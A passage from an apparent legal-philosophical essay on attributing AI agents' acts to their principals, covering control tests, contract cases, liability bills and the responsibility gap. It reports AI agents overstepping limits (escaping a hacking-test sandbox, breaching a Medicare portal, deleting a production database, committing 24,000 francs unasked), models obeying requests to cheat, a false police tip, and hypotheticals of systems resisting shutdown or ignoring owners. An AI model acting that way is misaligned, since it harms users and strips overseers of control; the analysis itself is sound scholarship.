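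The Court refused to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States. It held that even a decisive American role in choosing the contras' targets and planning their whole campaign would not be enough by itself. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The judges accepted that the contras had depended on American aid in the early years, but they did not have enough evidence of how far the United States had used the potential for control that this dependence gave it. The United States still lost much of the case, because the Court held it responsible for its own acts, such as arming the contras and having mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours.

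The other leading case concerned Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried him for crimes committed against civilians in Bosnia in 1992. Some of the charges applied only if the war there was international. The Yugoslav army had officially withdrawn, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf. A majority of the trial judges relied on the Nicaragua judgment and acquitted him of those charges.

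In 1999 the appeal judges reversed this. They held that a state needs only "overall control" of a group that has a military structure. The state must not only pay for and equip the group but also coordinate its military activity or help to plan it in general terms. It need not order any particular act. Yugoslavia met this test. The Bosnian Serb army had grown out of the Yugoslav army, and Yugoslavia kept paying many of its officers.

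The tests give different results because the Nicaragua test requires control of the particular operation, while the Tadić test requires only overall control of the organisation. Suppose the shipowner has a hundred captains, pays them all and plans the season's trade with them, and one of them rams a rival's boat. Under the Tadić test, the ramming would be attributed to her because she has overall control of the fleet. Under the Nicaragua test, it would be attributed to her only if she had directed that captain's conduct on that voyage. In the Nicaragua case itself, the United States had helped the contras with planning, and the judges in Tadić would probably have considered that help enough for attribution.

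The judges also had to decide different questions: in Nicaragua, whether a state was responsible for other people's crimes, and in Tadić, how to classify a war so that they could try a man for his own crimes. The International Court of Justice relied on this difference in 2007, in a case about the massacre of Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica. It kept the effective-control test for state responsibility and said that overall control stretched the link between a state and the act almost to breaking point. It did not hold Serbia responsible for committing genocide, but found it responsible for failing to prevent it, partly because Serbia had been in a position to influence the people who carried it out.

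Each test has a weakness. A government can avoid the Nicaragua test by handing over weapons and letting someone else give the orders. Under the Tadić test, a government may be responsible for an act it had forbidden. Similarly, the owner of an AI pricing system, who pays for it and sets its general purpose, would have overall control of nearly everything it does but effective control of hardly any individual contract.

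The Nicaragua judgment also conflicts with the American law of agency, under which an employer's right to control a captain is enough to make him an employee, even if the employer never uses that right. In the Nicaragua case, the court did not accept an unused potential for control as sufficient.

### Software as an instrument

American law does not treat a computer program as an agent, so the question of how much control makes someone an agent does not arise for software. Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person, an organisation, a government or something else that can hold rights and incur obligations. Kolt quotes the Restatement's comment: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." He observes that the words "at present" leave room for change, and that the drafters cited one article in support and none of the earlier scholars who had argued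 the opposite.

An owner may be worse off if her system cannot legally be her agent. Suppose she tells a human broker never to quote below cost, and the merchant has seen this instruction. If the broker quotes below cost anyway, he has neither actual nor apparent authority, and the contract doesn't bind her. But if a program is only her instrument, its quotation is her own. She then has to argue that she made a mistake, as if she had written down the wrong number herself.

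The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every American state except New York has adopted, takes the same approach. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does, but its official comments describe such a program as a tool. Two programs can form a contract for the people who use them even if nobody knew about the deal or its terms. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program can sometimes cancel, for example if the program gave her no chance to correct the mistake. The Act gives no such right to a firm whose own program makes the error.

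The drafters assumed that such programs could only do what somebody had programmed them to do, but in one comment they foresaw that artificial intelligence might learn from experience and alter its own instructions. They left it to the courts to adapt the definition if such systems appeared.

### Whose knowledge counts

Treating software as an instrument is difficult when contract law depends on what a party knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own program. In April 2017, after an oversight by Quoine, the exchange's software stopped receiving prices from other markets, and hardly any offers remained on the exchange. The software calculated that some customers who had traded on borrowed money no longer had enough security, and automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, on their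 behalf. The best offers left came from B2C2's program, at about ten bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate.

No human had taken part in the trades. Quoine noticed them the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known about it. But B2C2 had traded through a program, which had no knowledge of its own, and nobody at the company had been watching the trades.

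The majority looked instead at what the programmer knew and believed when he wrote the program, and at anything he learned before the trades. He had set the price of ten bitcoin as a fallback for times when the program lacked market data. He had not expected a buyer to accept it by mistake, and the majority found that he had not been trying to exploit such a mistake. So the contracts were valid, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing them.

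This solution depends on the kind of program involved. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same outputs, and a person had chosen the number that caused the trouble. The shipowner's system, however, learned to set prices in training. If it quotes the timber merchant a ruinous rate, its programmers may never have thought about timber, and the foreign developer's staff have never heard of her. A court might therefore learn nothing about the quotation by examining their state of mind.

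Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked how a reasonable trader would have reacted on learning what had happened. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach suits a learning system better, because the judge doesn't need to find out what a person was thinking when the price was set. It also makes contracts less certain, since a trader might have to give up a profit that his program earned without his knowledge.

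### Statements nobody at the firm wrote

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a man asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, as another page of the airline's website made clear. When the airline refused the reduction, he took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

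Desai and Riedl report that Air Canada argued it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because it considered the chatbot part of the website and the airline responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the man about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

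The tribunal held the airline responsible because it had put the chatbot in front of its customers and one of them had reasonably relied on it. It did so without needing to decide how much control the airline had over each answer. Desai and Riedl add that a chatbot built from fixed rules rather than a language model can make the same kind of error, so the case does not depend on new technology.

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich went further. It held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, and ordered it to stop repeating them. The claims had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the summary described one publishing house as running subscription scams under changing names.

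Google had relied on a rule that protects search engines. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the company said it only displayed other people's information automatically and did not adopt it as its own. Under that rule, Google would have been liable only once it knew of an obvious violation. The court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the results for themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

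PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's three reasons for denying the privilege. The summaries use their own wording, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them like ordinary search results would leave people harmed by false summaries with no legal remedy. None of these reasons requires that anyone at Google had read the summary or could have stopped it in time.

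The judges held that AI statements are not protected as free speech because an algorithm produces them, Security Management reports. Google therefore could not defend the summaries as its opinion, even though it had to answer for them as its own words. The company said it would appeal.

The order bears more directly on control than the finding of liability does. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, which makes sense only if it can keep its system from repeating the claims. If Google could not do this before the ruling, it now has a strong reason to learn how.

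### Whether agency law suits AI agents

Kolt believes that agency law can help people govern AI agents even if a program is not legally an agent. Its rules deal with the problem that instructions never cover everything. An agent must interpret instructions reasonably, work out what the principal would want, and sometimes go back and ask. The agent must also tell the principal facts she would want to know. Because the agent owes her a duty of loyalty, she doesn't have to list every way it might exploit a gap in her instructions. Kolt notes that this duty is especially relevant to AI agents because companies build them for profit and a user may not notice a conflict of interest.

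Desai and Riedl object to taking the analogy further. Agency requires consent from both sides, and software cannot consent. The law also disciplines human agents with penalties that would not deter a program. An agent who exceeds his authority may have to honour the contract himself, lose his pay or even face criminal charges.

These objections are stronger against the rules between the principal and the agent than against the rules that protect outsiders. When the merchant in Riga holds the shipowner to a contract, he wants his cargo carried and does not care whether the broker owes the owner loyalty. The American Law Institute already separates a person's power to bind someone else from his capacity to owe duties. A court could therefore hold the owner to her system's contracts without pretending that the system has obligations. The threat of having to pay can also deter the owner, even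 if it does not deter the system.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problem and does not ask courts to apply it directly. Desai and Riedl treat it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and would like developers to train loyalty into their systems. Kolt proposes that AI agents should serve wider interests, be more visible to outsiders and come with clear liability, but Desai and Riedl object that these proposals don't specify what an engineer should build.

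Their alternative relies largely on application programming interfaces (APIs), which determine what requests one program accepts from another. Someone may tell an agent to buy two pints of blueberries for at most $4 a pint, but the agent can't do it unless the shop's software accepts the order. The shop can refuse to deal with the agent or demand proof of who is behind it. In their view, software can also be more dependable than a person in some respects. A human agent can easily ignore a duty to report to his principal, while developers can build reporting into a program.

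This works well for limits somebody can state in advance. It would have settled the grain case, since the merchant's software could have checked the broker's authority on Tuesday and found that it had ended. It helps less against bad judgment. Desai and Riedl themselves mention the agent that Anthropic put in charge of a small office shop, which sold goods at a loss and let people talk it into stocking tungsten cubes. An interface that only blocks forbidden purchases would still allow unwise ones. Reporting also has weaknesses because, as Kolt notes, researchers still can't reliably tell what an AI agent "knows" or whether it passes that on accurately.

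### One system, several controllers

Courts usually consider one principal, but several parties shape what an AI agent does. The developer trains it and can change how it tends to behave, but may never see the work it does for a particular customer. The deployer decides what accounts and tools it can use, but often can't retrain it. The user, perhaps a clerk in the deployer's chartering department, gives it a task and may know nothing about its training or what it has access to. If the agent charters a ship that nobody needs, each of them can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented it. Some philosophers fear that this leaves a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for blame.

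Under the Restatement, an agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An AI agent that starts other agents can't bear that responsibility, so one of the people involved has to.

The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that a principal's liability for wrongful harm depends on her degree of control over the agent. If judges applied agency law mechanically, it could encourage firms to reduce their liability by controlling their AI agents less. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar whom Kolt also cites, thinks agency law stops being useful where an AI system's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble, because a principal is not liable for acts an agent was not authorized to take. Others whom Kolt cites say instead that the case for applying agency law gets stronger as a system becomes more autonomous.

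Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it. Suppose 500 shipping firms use the same system, and a flaw in its training makes each firm's use cost outsiders 2,000 a year. Each firm could guard against the flaw for 1,000, and the developer could remove it for 100,000. If only the firms are liable, each will pay for its own protection, at a total cost of 500,000. If the developer is liable for the full 1,000,000 in yearly harm, it will remove the flaw for a fifth of what the firms would have spent.

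The answer may be reversed for a different fault. If the system quotes ruinously low rates because the owner told it to keep the ships full and forgot to set a minimum price, she can correct this in a minute, while the developer would have to check the instructions of 500 firms.

However, the party that could have prevented a harm is not always able to pay for it. A small deployer may have been able to stop the harm but be bankrupt, while the large developer with the money to compensate the victim may have had no way to foresee what that deployer would do. The contract between them can also shift the cost. Desai and Riedl expect companies that offer AI agents as a service to disclaim perfect operation in their terms, as software companies already do, and to have much more bargaining power than their customers.

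Kolt also draws on a rule that makes principals liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. Judges could apply a similar rule to each party, making the developer liable for careless training and the owner for careless supervision. This would match liability to each party's control more closely than treating one party as the only principal. Its weakness is that people are normally liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and AI agents often do things that nobody foresaw. Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents.

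### What a judgment reveals about control

Suppose a tribunal would hold an airline responsible for its chatbot's answers whether or not anyone at the airline could have corrected them. The judgment would then be equally likely with or without that control (a likelihood ratio of 1), so, like the shipowner's year of untroubled results, it is not evidence that the airline was in control.

Some judgments are better evidence of actual control than others. A finding of effective control, in the sense of the Nicaragua case, is good evidence that a government directed the operation, because the court would not otherwise have made it. A finding that a ship's captain is an employee shows that the owner had the right to direct his work, though he might have ignored her. Suppose the owner told her broker to stop making contracts for her, but a judge holds her to a grain contract the broker then made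 with a merchant, on the ground of apparent authority. That judgment shows only that she had once let the merchant believe the broker could act for her.

A court's refusal to attribute an act to a principal does not prove that the principal lacked control. In the Nicaragua case, the judges thought that the contras had at one time depended on American aid, so the United States may have been able to stop them by threatening to withdraw it. The Court could refuse to attribute the contras' acts to the United States without finding that it lacked this power.

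Attribution can nevertheless change how much control a principal has later. Suppose the owner could pay 30 a year to have someone check her system's contracts, which would save her customers 100. She may not bother if the customers have to bear their own losses, but if the law makes her pay for them, she gains 70 by checking. This works only if she can buy some form of checking. If nobody can follow what the system does, liability won't give her control over it, and she will either keep using the system and pay the damages or stop using it.

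In law, a principal is supposed to be able to assess, instruct and dismiss her agent. If she could no longer do any of these things with a human broker, a court might doubt that he was still her agent. But a program counts as her instrument, so its contracts could still bind her even if she had less control over it than a principal is supposed to have over a person.

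## Who answers when nobody ordered the act

A court can hold the shipowner to her system's contracts without deciding that she did anything wrong, but blame is harder to assign. Suppose the system declares a load of lithium batteries as furniture, because furniture is cheaper to ship, and a dockworker burns his hands in the fire that follows. The owner and the developer's engineers can all truthfully say that they never asked for this, did not know about it and would have forbidden it.

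### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that in some cases like this nobody is to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to make it behave differently.
2. Some machines go on learning while they are in use, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict what they will do.
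3. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the things these machines do.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm that results.

One of Matthias's examples was a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and one day leaves a passenger waiting for half an hour. The programmers wrote the learning algorithm, but not the rule it learned. He thought it would be unjust to hold them responsible and unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines.

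Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and Sparrow thought blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer did not order the attack, and the more the aircraft decides for itself, the less his orders explain what it did. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because in a just war someone must be able to answer for the deaths.

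A machine's inability to suffer is only one obstacle to holding it responsible. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) takes no position on whether AI systems are conscious. He points out that an AI system has no stake in what it does comparable to a human operator's career. A developer might try to create one by giving the system a strong interest in its own survival, but DeBardeleben warns that the system might then resist shutdown or hide its defects.

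Matthias's argument works only if "control" means the same thing in its first two premises. If it means being able to predict and change each act, people do not control learning machines. But they do not control dogs in that sense either, and people still blame a man who lets a savage dog loose in a playground, although he could not have predicted which child it would bite. If control means only being able to limit the kind and amount of harm, the man had it, and so do many people who deploy AI agents. The responsibility gap then covers only harms that nobody could have limited.

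### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people blame him for the crash because he chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing. The shipowner couldn't control the false declaration when her system filed it, but she did control the earlier decision to let the system file declarations that nobody would check.

Tracing requires that she could have foreseen the harm when she made that choice. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, doubts that either the user or the developer can usually foresee exactly how an agent will do damage. Other scholars reply that it is enough to foresee the kind of failure. Nobody could have predicted the batteries, but it was predictable that a system looking for cheap freight might misdescribe a cargo. Yao accepts that this may create a duty of care, but objects that it does not settle how to divide the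 fault among several parties.

The number of firms using a system affects who should answer for an accident. Suppose 500 firms use the same system, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious fire in any year. Each firm might reasonably accept that risk, but the chance of at least one fire among them in a given year is about 39%. A firm that has a fire acted no differently from the others, so it was mostly unlucky. The developer sold the system to all of them and should have expected a fire about every two years.

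Even so, the developer is to blame only if it was wrong to sell the system at that level of risk. A vaccine manufacturer also expects its product to harm a few people, and may still be right to sell it. If everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway, we can't trace the blame to anyone. That is a gap of a sort, but people usually call such harm an accident, and it happened long before there were learning machines.

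### Commanders and supervisors

Sven Nyholm objected in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that arguments like Sparrow's treat the machine as if it acted alone. Self-driving cars and military robots pursue goals that people give them, and the people supervising them can stop them or change how they work. Nyholm therefore holds the humans in charge responsible, much as one would hold a manager responsible for what a subordinate does. He thinks it is difficult to decide which human that is. The person in the car may be able to take the wheel, but the manufacturer collects data on how the car drives and updates its software.

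Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argued that a commander does have control over an autonomous weapon. Roughly, she controls whether harm occurs if it depends reliably on her order, meaning that it would happen if she sent the weapon but not if she kept it back, even in slightly different circumstances. She doesn't need to control how the weapon picks its targets. The requirement of reliability explains why the merchant who booked space for his timber did not control the collision with the fishing boat, since the same booking would not have led to a collision on a slightly different tide.

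The reliability requirement also limits the reply. If the owner's system misdescribes a cargo once in ten thousand voyages, for reasons nobody understands, the resulting fire doesn't depend reliably on anything she ordered. On Himmelreich's account, commanders are responsible for harm that depends reliably on their orders, but not for freak events.

Nyholm's account has a different weakness. A supervisor who notices hardly any of the bad declarations can't stop the rest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". The person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

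### Paying without being to blame

The docker needs money for his treatment whether or not anyone is to blame. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm she caused even if she took every precaution. American courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that would apply it to the developers of the most powerful AI systems if those systems cause catastrophic harm.

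Part of the institute's case is that a victim can hardly prove a developer was careless when only the company can see the record of its design, training and safety decisions. The institute also complains that developers use their contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which can do little to test or repair the model.

Strict liability can get victims compensated, but it doesn't identify anyone to blame. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that people who have suffered a serious wrong want someone punished for it, and that when a robot causes the harm, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. Victims may then settle on a scapegoat. Baum and colleagues would require the head of the research group to answer for what happened even without being at fault. This would give victims some of what they want, but they would still have nobody to blame.

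DeBardeleben adds that unless the prospect of paying leads an organisation to restrict and check its agent beforehand, liability only settles who pays afterwards.

### Three events of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the test escaped its closed environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. By DeBardeleben's account, OpenAI had told the system to attempt advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. He describes a single agent driven by two models. In *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese article on a later Senate hearing, 葉 (2026) puts the number at about 1,200 agents.

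No person directed the individual steps. Hugging Face saw the whole attack only afterwards, when it reconstructed some 17,600 actions taken over several days. It could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch off the agents. The attack lasted long enough for someone at OpenAI to step in, if anyone there had been watching and understood what was happening. OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the intrusion, though disclosure alone does not mean it accepted liability.

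DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because it was still pursuing the task it had been given. This is an easy case for tracing because OpenAI foresaw the danger well enough to build containment against it, so it can't say that this kind of harm was unimaginable.

An OpenAI agent had already breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The agent was again OpenAI's, and OpenAI had set the limits on its task. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of the breach until September. Until then, it could not respond by closing the portal or warning its users. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

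The delay matters because nobody can demand an explanation for an act they haven't heard of. According to 葉, Senator Ruben Gallego raised the lack of mandatory reporting of rogue models at the Senate hearing. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm, and warned them against failing to take responsibility. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a false tip to the police during testing.

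PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, was an ordinary customer of the coding tool Cursor. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in April 2026 that Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. The company had given the agent a routine task in a test environment, and the task did not include touching live data.

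Nobody at PocketOS could have seen the deletion and stopped it within nine seconds. The hosting company, Railway, was better placed to prevent it, because its software could have required confirmation or delayed the deletion. Crane put much of the blame on Cursor and Railway. Railway, which could most easily keep it from happening again, recovered the data and changed its software so that such deletions no longer take effect at once.

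When Crane asked the agent what had happened, it wrote a list of the rules it had broken. The agent lost nothing by this apparent acceptance of responsibility, which could not restore the data or compensate a car-rental firm that had lost its bookings.

Crane could have foreseen some risk of this kind. In July 2025 an agent from another company, Replit, had deleted a production database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. Each such report makes the next deletion easier to foresee, which strengthens the case for blaming the people who gave the agent access. It strengthens the case for blaming the suppliers at least as much, since they can read the same reports and have thousands of customers.

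Yao would use the log of an agent's exchanges with its user to find the point at which the agent departed from its assigned task. In one of his cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the man slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was outside the task, so Yao would ask whether the agent had ever sought the man's approval for it.

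Yao's test compares the act with the mandate, so it avoids the question of intent that makes the law's exception for errant employees hard to apply to machines. When the agent has drifted beyond anything the user could have endorsed, he would turn to the developer's liability for a defective product. But the test needs a clear mandate. If the man had said only "get me into Davos, whatever it takes", the log might not show any departure from it.

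### Getting what one did not ask for

So far the principal has been innocent, but a principal may prefer not to give an order because she wants the result without having asked for it.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how these participants could instruct it.

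| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| By writing explicit rules for the machine | about 75% |
| By choosing the data that trained the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a goal between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

To cheat, a participant who wrote rules had to tell the machine to report a six when the die showed a one, while a participant who set a goal only had to turn a dial towards profit. The machine then misreported the rolls without an explicit instruction to do so. The pattern was similar when people could choose whether to delegate.

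In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. They did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people. The models usually obeyed requests to cheat, while most of the people refused to cheat fully. The people refused even though obeying would have paid them more. Telling the models not to cheat on this particular task reduced their compliance with requests to cheat but usually did not end it. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, when a machine complies, someone who wants a dishonest result no longer needs to find a person willing to help.

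The experiments show that many people will take a dishonest gain if they can avoid describing it. But we can't use them to estimate how many firms choose vague mandates in order to cheat, because the stakes were small and real principals also have honest reasons to be vague, such as not knowing the best way to do the work.

The law can make a vague mandate more or less attractive. Suppose false cargo declarations are worth 50 to a shipowner, the authorities discover half of them, and the fine is 200. If she orders them in writing, she expects to pay 100 in fines, so she won't do it. If she only tells the system to maximise profit, and a prosecutor must prove that she knew about the false declarations, he may succeed in one discovered case out of five. Her expected fine is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 200 = 20, and she gains 30. Under strict liability, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that she knew,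 so she expects to pay 100 either way and gains nothing by keeping the mandate vague.

She could also add "within the law" to her instructions, as she did in her original mandate. Adding those words takes no effort, so a judge would learn little from them about what she wanted. He would learn more if she had paid someone to check the declarations.

Yao's test would give her a reason to be specific, because the vaguer her mandate is, the harder it is for her to argue that the system departed from it.

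### What the American proposals require

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks American law has a gap. He told Bloomberg that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc explains that the main hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts by itself. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University raised the same difficulty at the Senate hearing.

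Weil's claim is most convincing for crimes. A victim can still sue a careless developer or deployer for damages, and Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, stops defendants from escaping liability merely by showing that the AI system acted autonomously. But a claim for carelessness also fails if everyone was careful.

Suppose the shipowner's system breaks into a rival's booking records to learn its prices. The shipowner did not ask for this and had no reason to expect it, and the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. The rival sues in an American court.

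The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. According to 葉, an operator would be criminally and civilly liable if she knew that her agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator could therefore be liable for an attack she did not control, and so could a developer that failed to use the control it could have had.

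In the hard case, both the owner and the developer would escape liability. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI knew that its models could hack because it was testing that ability, so the dispute would be about whether its containment was reasonable. On 1 October, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described the bill as upcoming, but later that day Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the senators had introduced it.

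The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* goes further. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care in designing a system or warning about it. It would also make them strictly liable for a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold, even if they had exercised "all possible care". The bill's definition of design includes unexpected skills and behaviours that appear in the system, so a developer could not easily argue that nobody had designed the break-in.

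The rival would still have to show a defect, but courts could sometimes infer one from the incident without proof of exactly what went wrong. This would partly address the Future of Life Institute's complaint about evidence. The bill would also ban contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

Under the bill, a deployer would normally be liable only if she had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and the shipowner did neither. But the system's developer is a foreign company, and if the court has no jurisdiction over it, the rival could hold her liable to the same extent as the developer. She would then answer for training she never saw and could not change. She could try to recover the money from the developer, but she might face the same jurisdiction problem as the rival.

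Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, released as a draft in October 2026, would make developers liable even when nobody ordered the harmful act. Stanciuc reports that they would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) adds that the act aims to make it easier for third parties to sue. Of these proposals, it makes liability depend least on control, since a developer would be liable for harm it could not reasonably have prevented.

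Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identifies the choice between strict liability and liability only for failing to take reasonable precautions as a core dispute. Suppose a feature earns its developer 200 and, even with reasonable care, does 300 of harm to outsiders. A developer liable only for carelessness will keep selling the feature, while one under strict liability will withdraw it because it must pay for all the harm. Withdrawing it is the right result if nobody else benefits. But if customers gain another 400 that the developer can't capture in the price, withdrawal causes a net loss of 300. Strict liability works best when a developer can charge for most of the good its product does.

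Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Bessent told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in January 2025, has taken a narrower view of what toolmakers should answer for. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a tool is not unlawful just because someone might use it to deceive. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

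Ferguson's objection concerned people misusing a tool, so it doesn't settle what he would say about an agent that deceives someone when its user didn't ask it to. But his objection is hard to reconcile with Bessent's principle. If creators are liable for everything their systems generate, it should not matter that a customer asked for the fake review.

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed making control the test of liability. Prosecutors could seek criminal penalties against companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that takes part in a crime. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), this would include companies with practical control over the system's "design, training, deployment or safety settings". CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension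 for AI companies* has "and" instead of "or". The shipowner has practical control over deployment but none over training, so the difference could decide her case.

Uthmeier's office did not release the proposal's full text or specify what a company would have to know or intend. Without such a requirement, a company with practical control over a system could be criminally liable for an act it did not control. Legislators will not consider the proposal before March unless someone calls a special session.

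The federal Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and runs it, monitoring it and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The bill's sponsors describe no liability rule and no test of practical control. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) expected representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler to introduce it on 3 September, but Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) gives the date as 9 September.

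The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar purpose but applies to developers. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

Both bills would require organisations to have some control before anything goes wrong, instead of leaving a court to decide afterwards who had control. They could also affect later lawsuits. If the shipowner had kept a list of what her system could reach and could have cut off its access within a minute, she would find it harder to persuade a judge that nobody could have kept the system out of her rival's records.

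## When control passes from the principal to the AI system

A law that requires firms to keep control of their AI agents is hard to enforce without some way to tell when a firm has lost it. A regulator could draw the line in at least four places. Control might pass to the system when

- the principal can no longer judge its proposals for herself (judgment),
- her orders no longer change what happens (orders),
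- she can no longer withdraw its mandate (withdrawal), or
- it would prevail if it resisted her (resistance).

The shipping firm could cross these lines years apart. In year two, the system starts combining cargoes from forty ports in ways nobody at the firm can follow, and the owner signs whatever it proposes. In year four, she closes the chartering department, after which the firm would run out of cash before it could staff a new one. In year six, she gives the system sole access to the bank accounts, the customer records and the controls of its own servers, so it could shut her out, though it doesn't try to. In year nine, the supplier installs a new version, which runs the firm as profitably as before but ignores everything she tells it.

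Control passed in year two, four, six or nine, depending on which line marks the transfer, and the accounts look equally healthy throughout. The lines can also be crossed in a different order. For example, someone who buys a rigid tariff program may find on the first day that it takes no instructions, even though she understands every price it quotes and could replace it within days.

Losing the ability to judge an AI system's proposals does the least damage when the principal's orders still work. A passenger in a strange city can't judge the driver's route, but if she asks for the hospital instead of the station, she will get to the hospital. Her ignorance does limit which orders she can enforce. If she asks for the best hospital, she has to trust that the driver has chosen it.

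From year four to year nine the owner could not do without the system, but it still followed her orders. She could have told it to train ten people to do its work, then dismissed it a year or so later. An owner whose system does not follow her orders can also regain control if she is able to replace it with one that does. In year nine the owner can neither direct the system nor replace it, which is a good reason to treat that date as more serious than the earlier ones.

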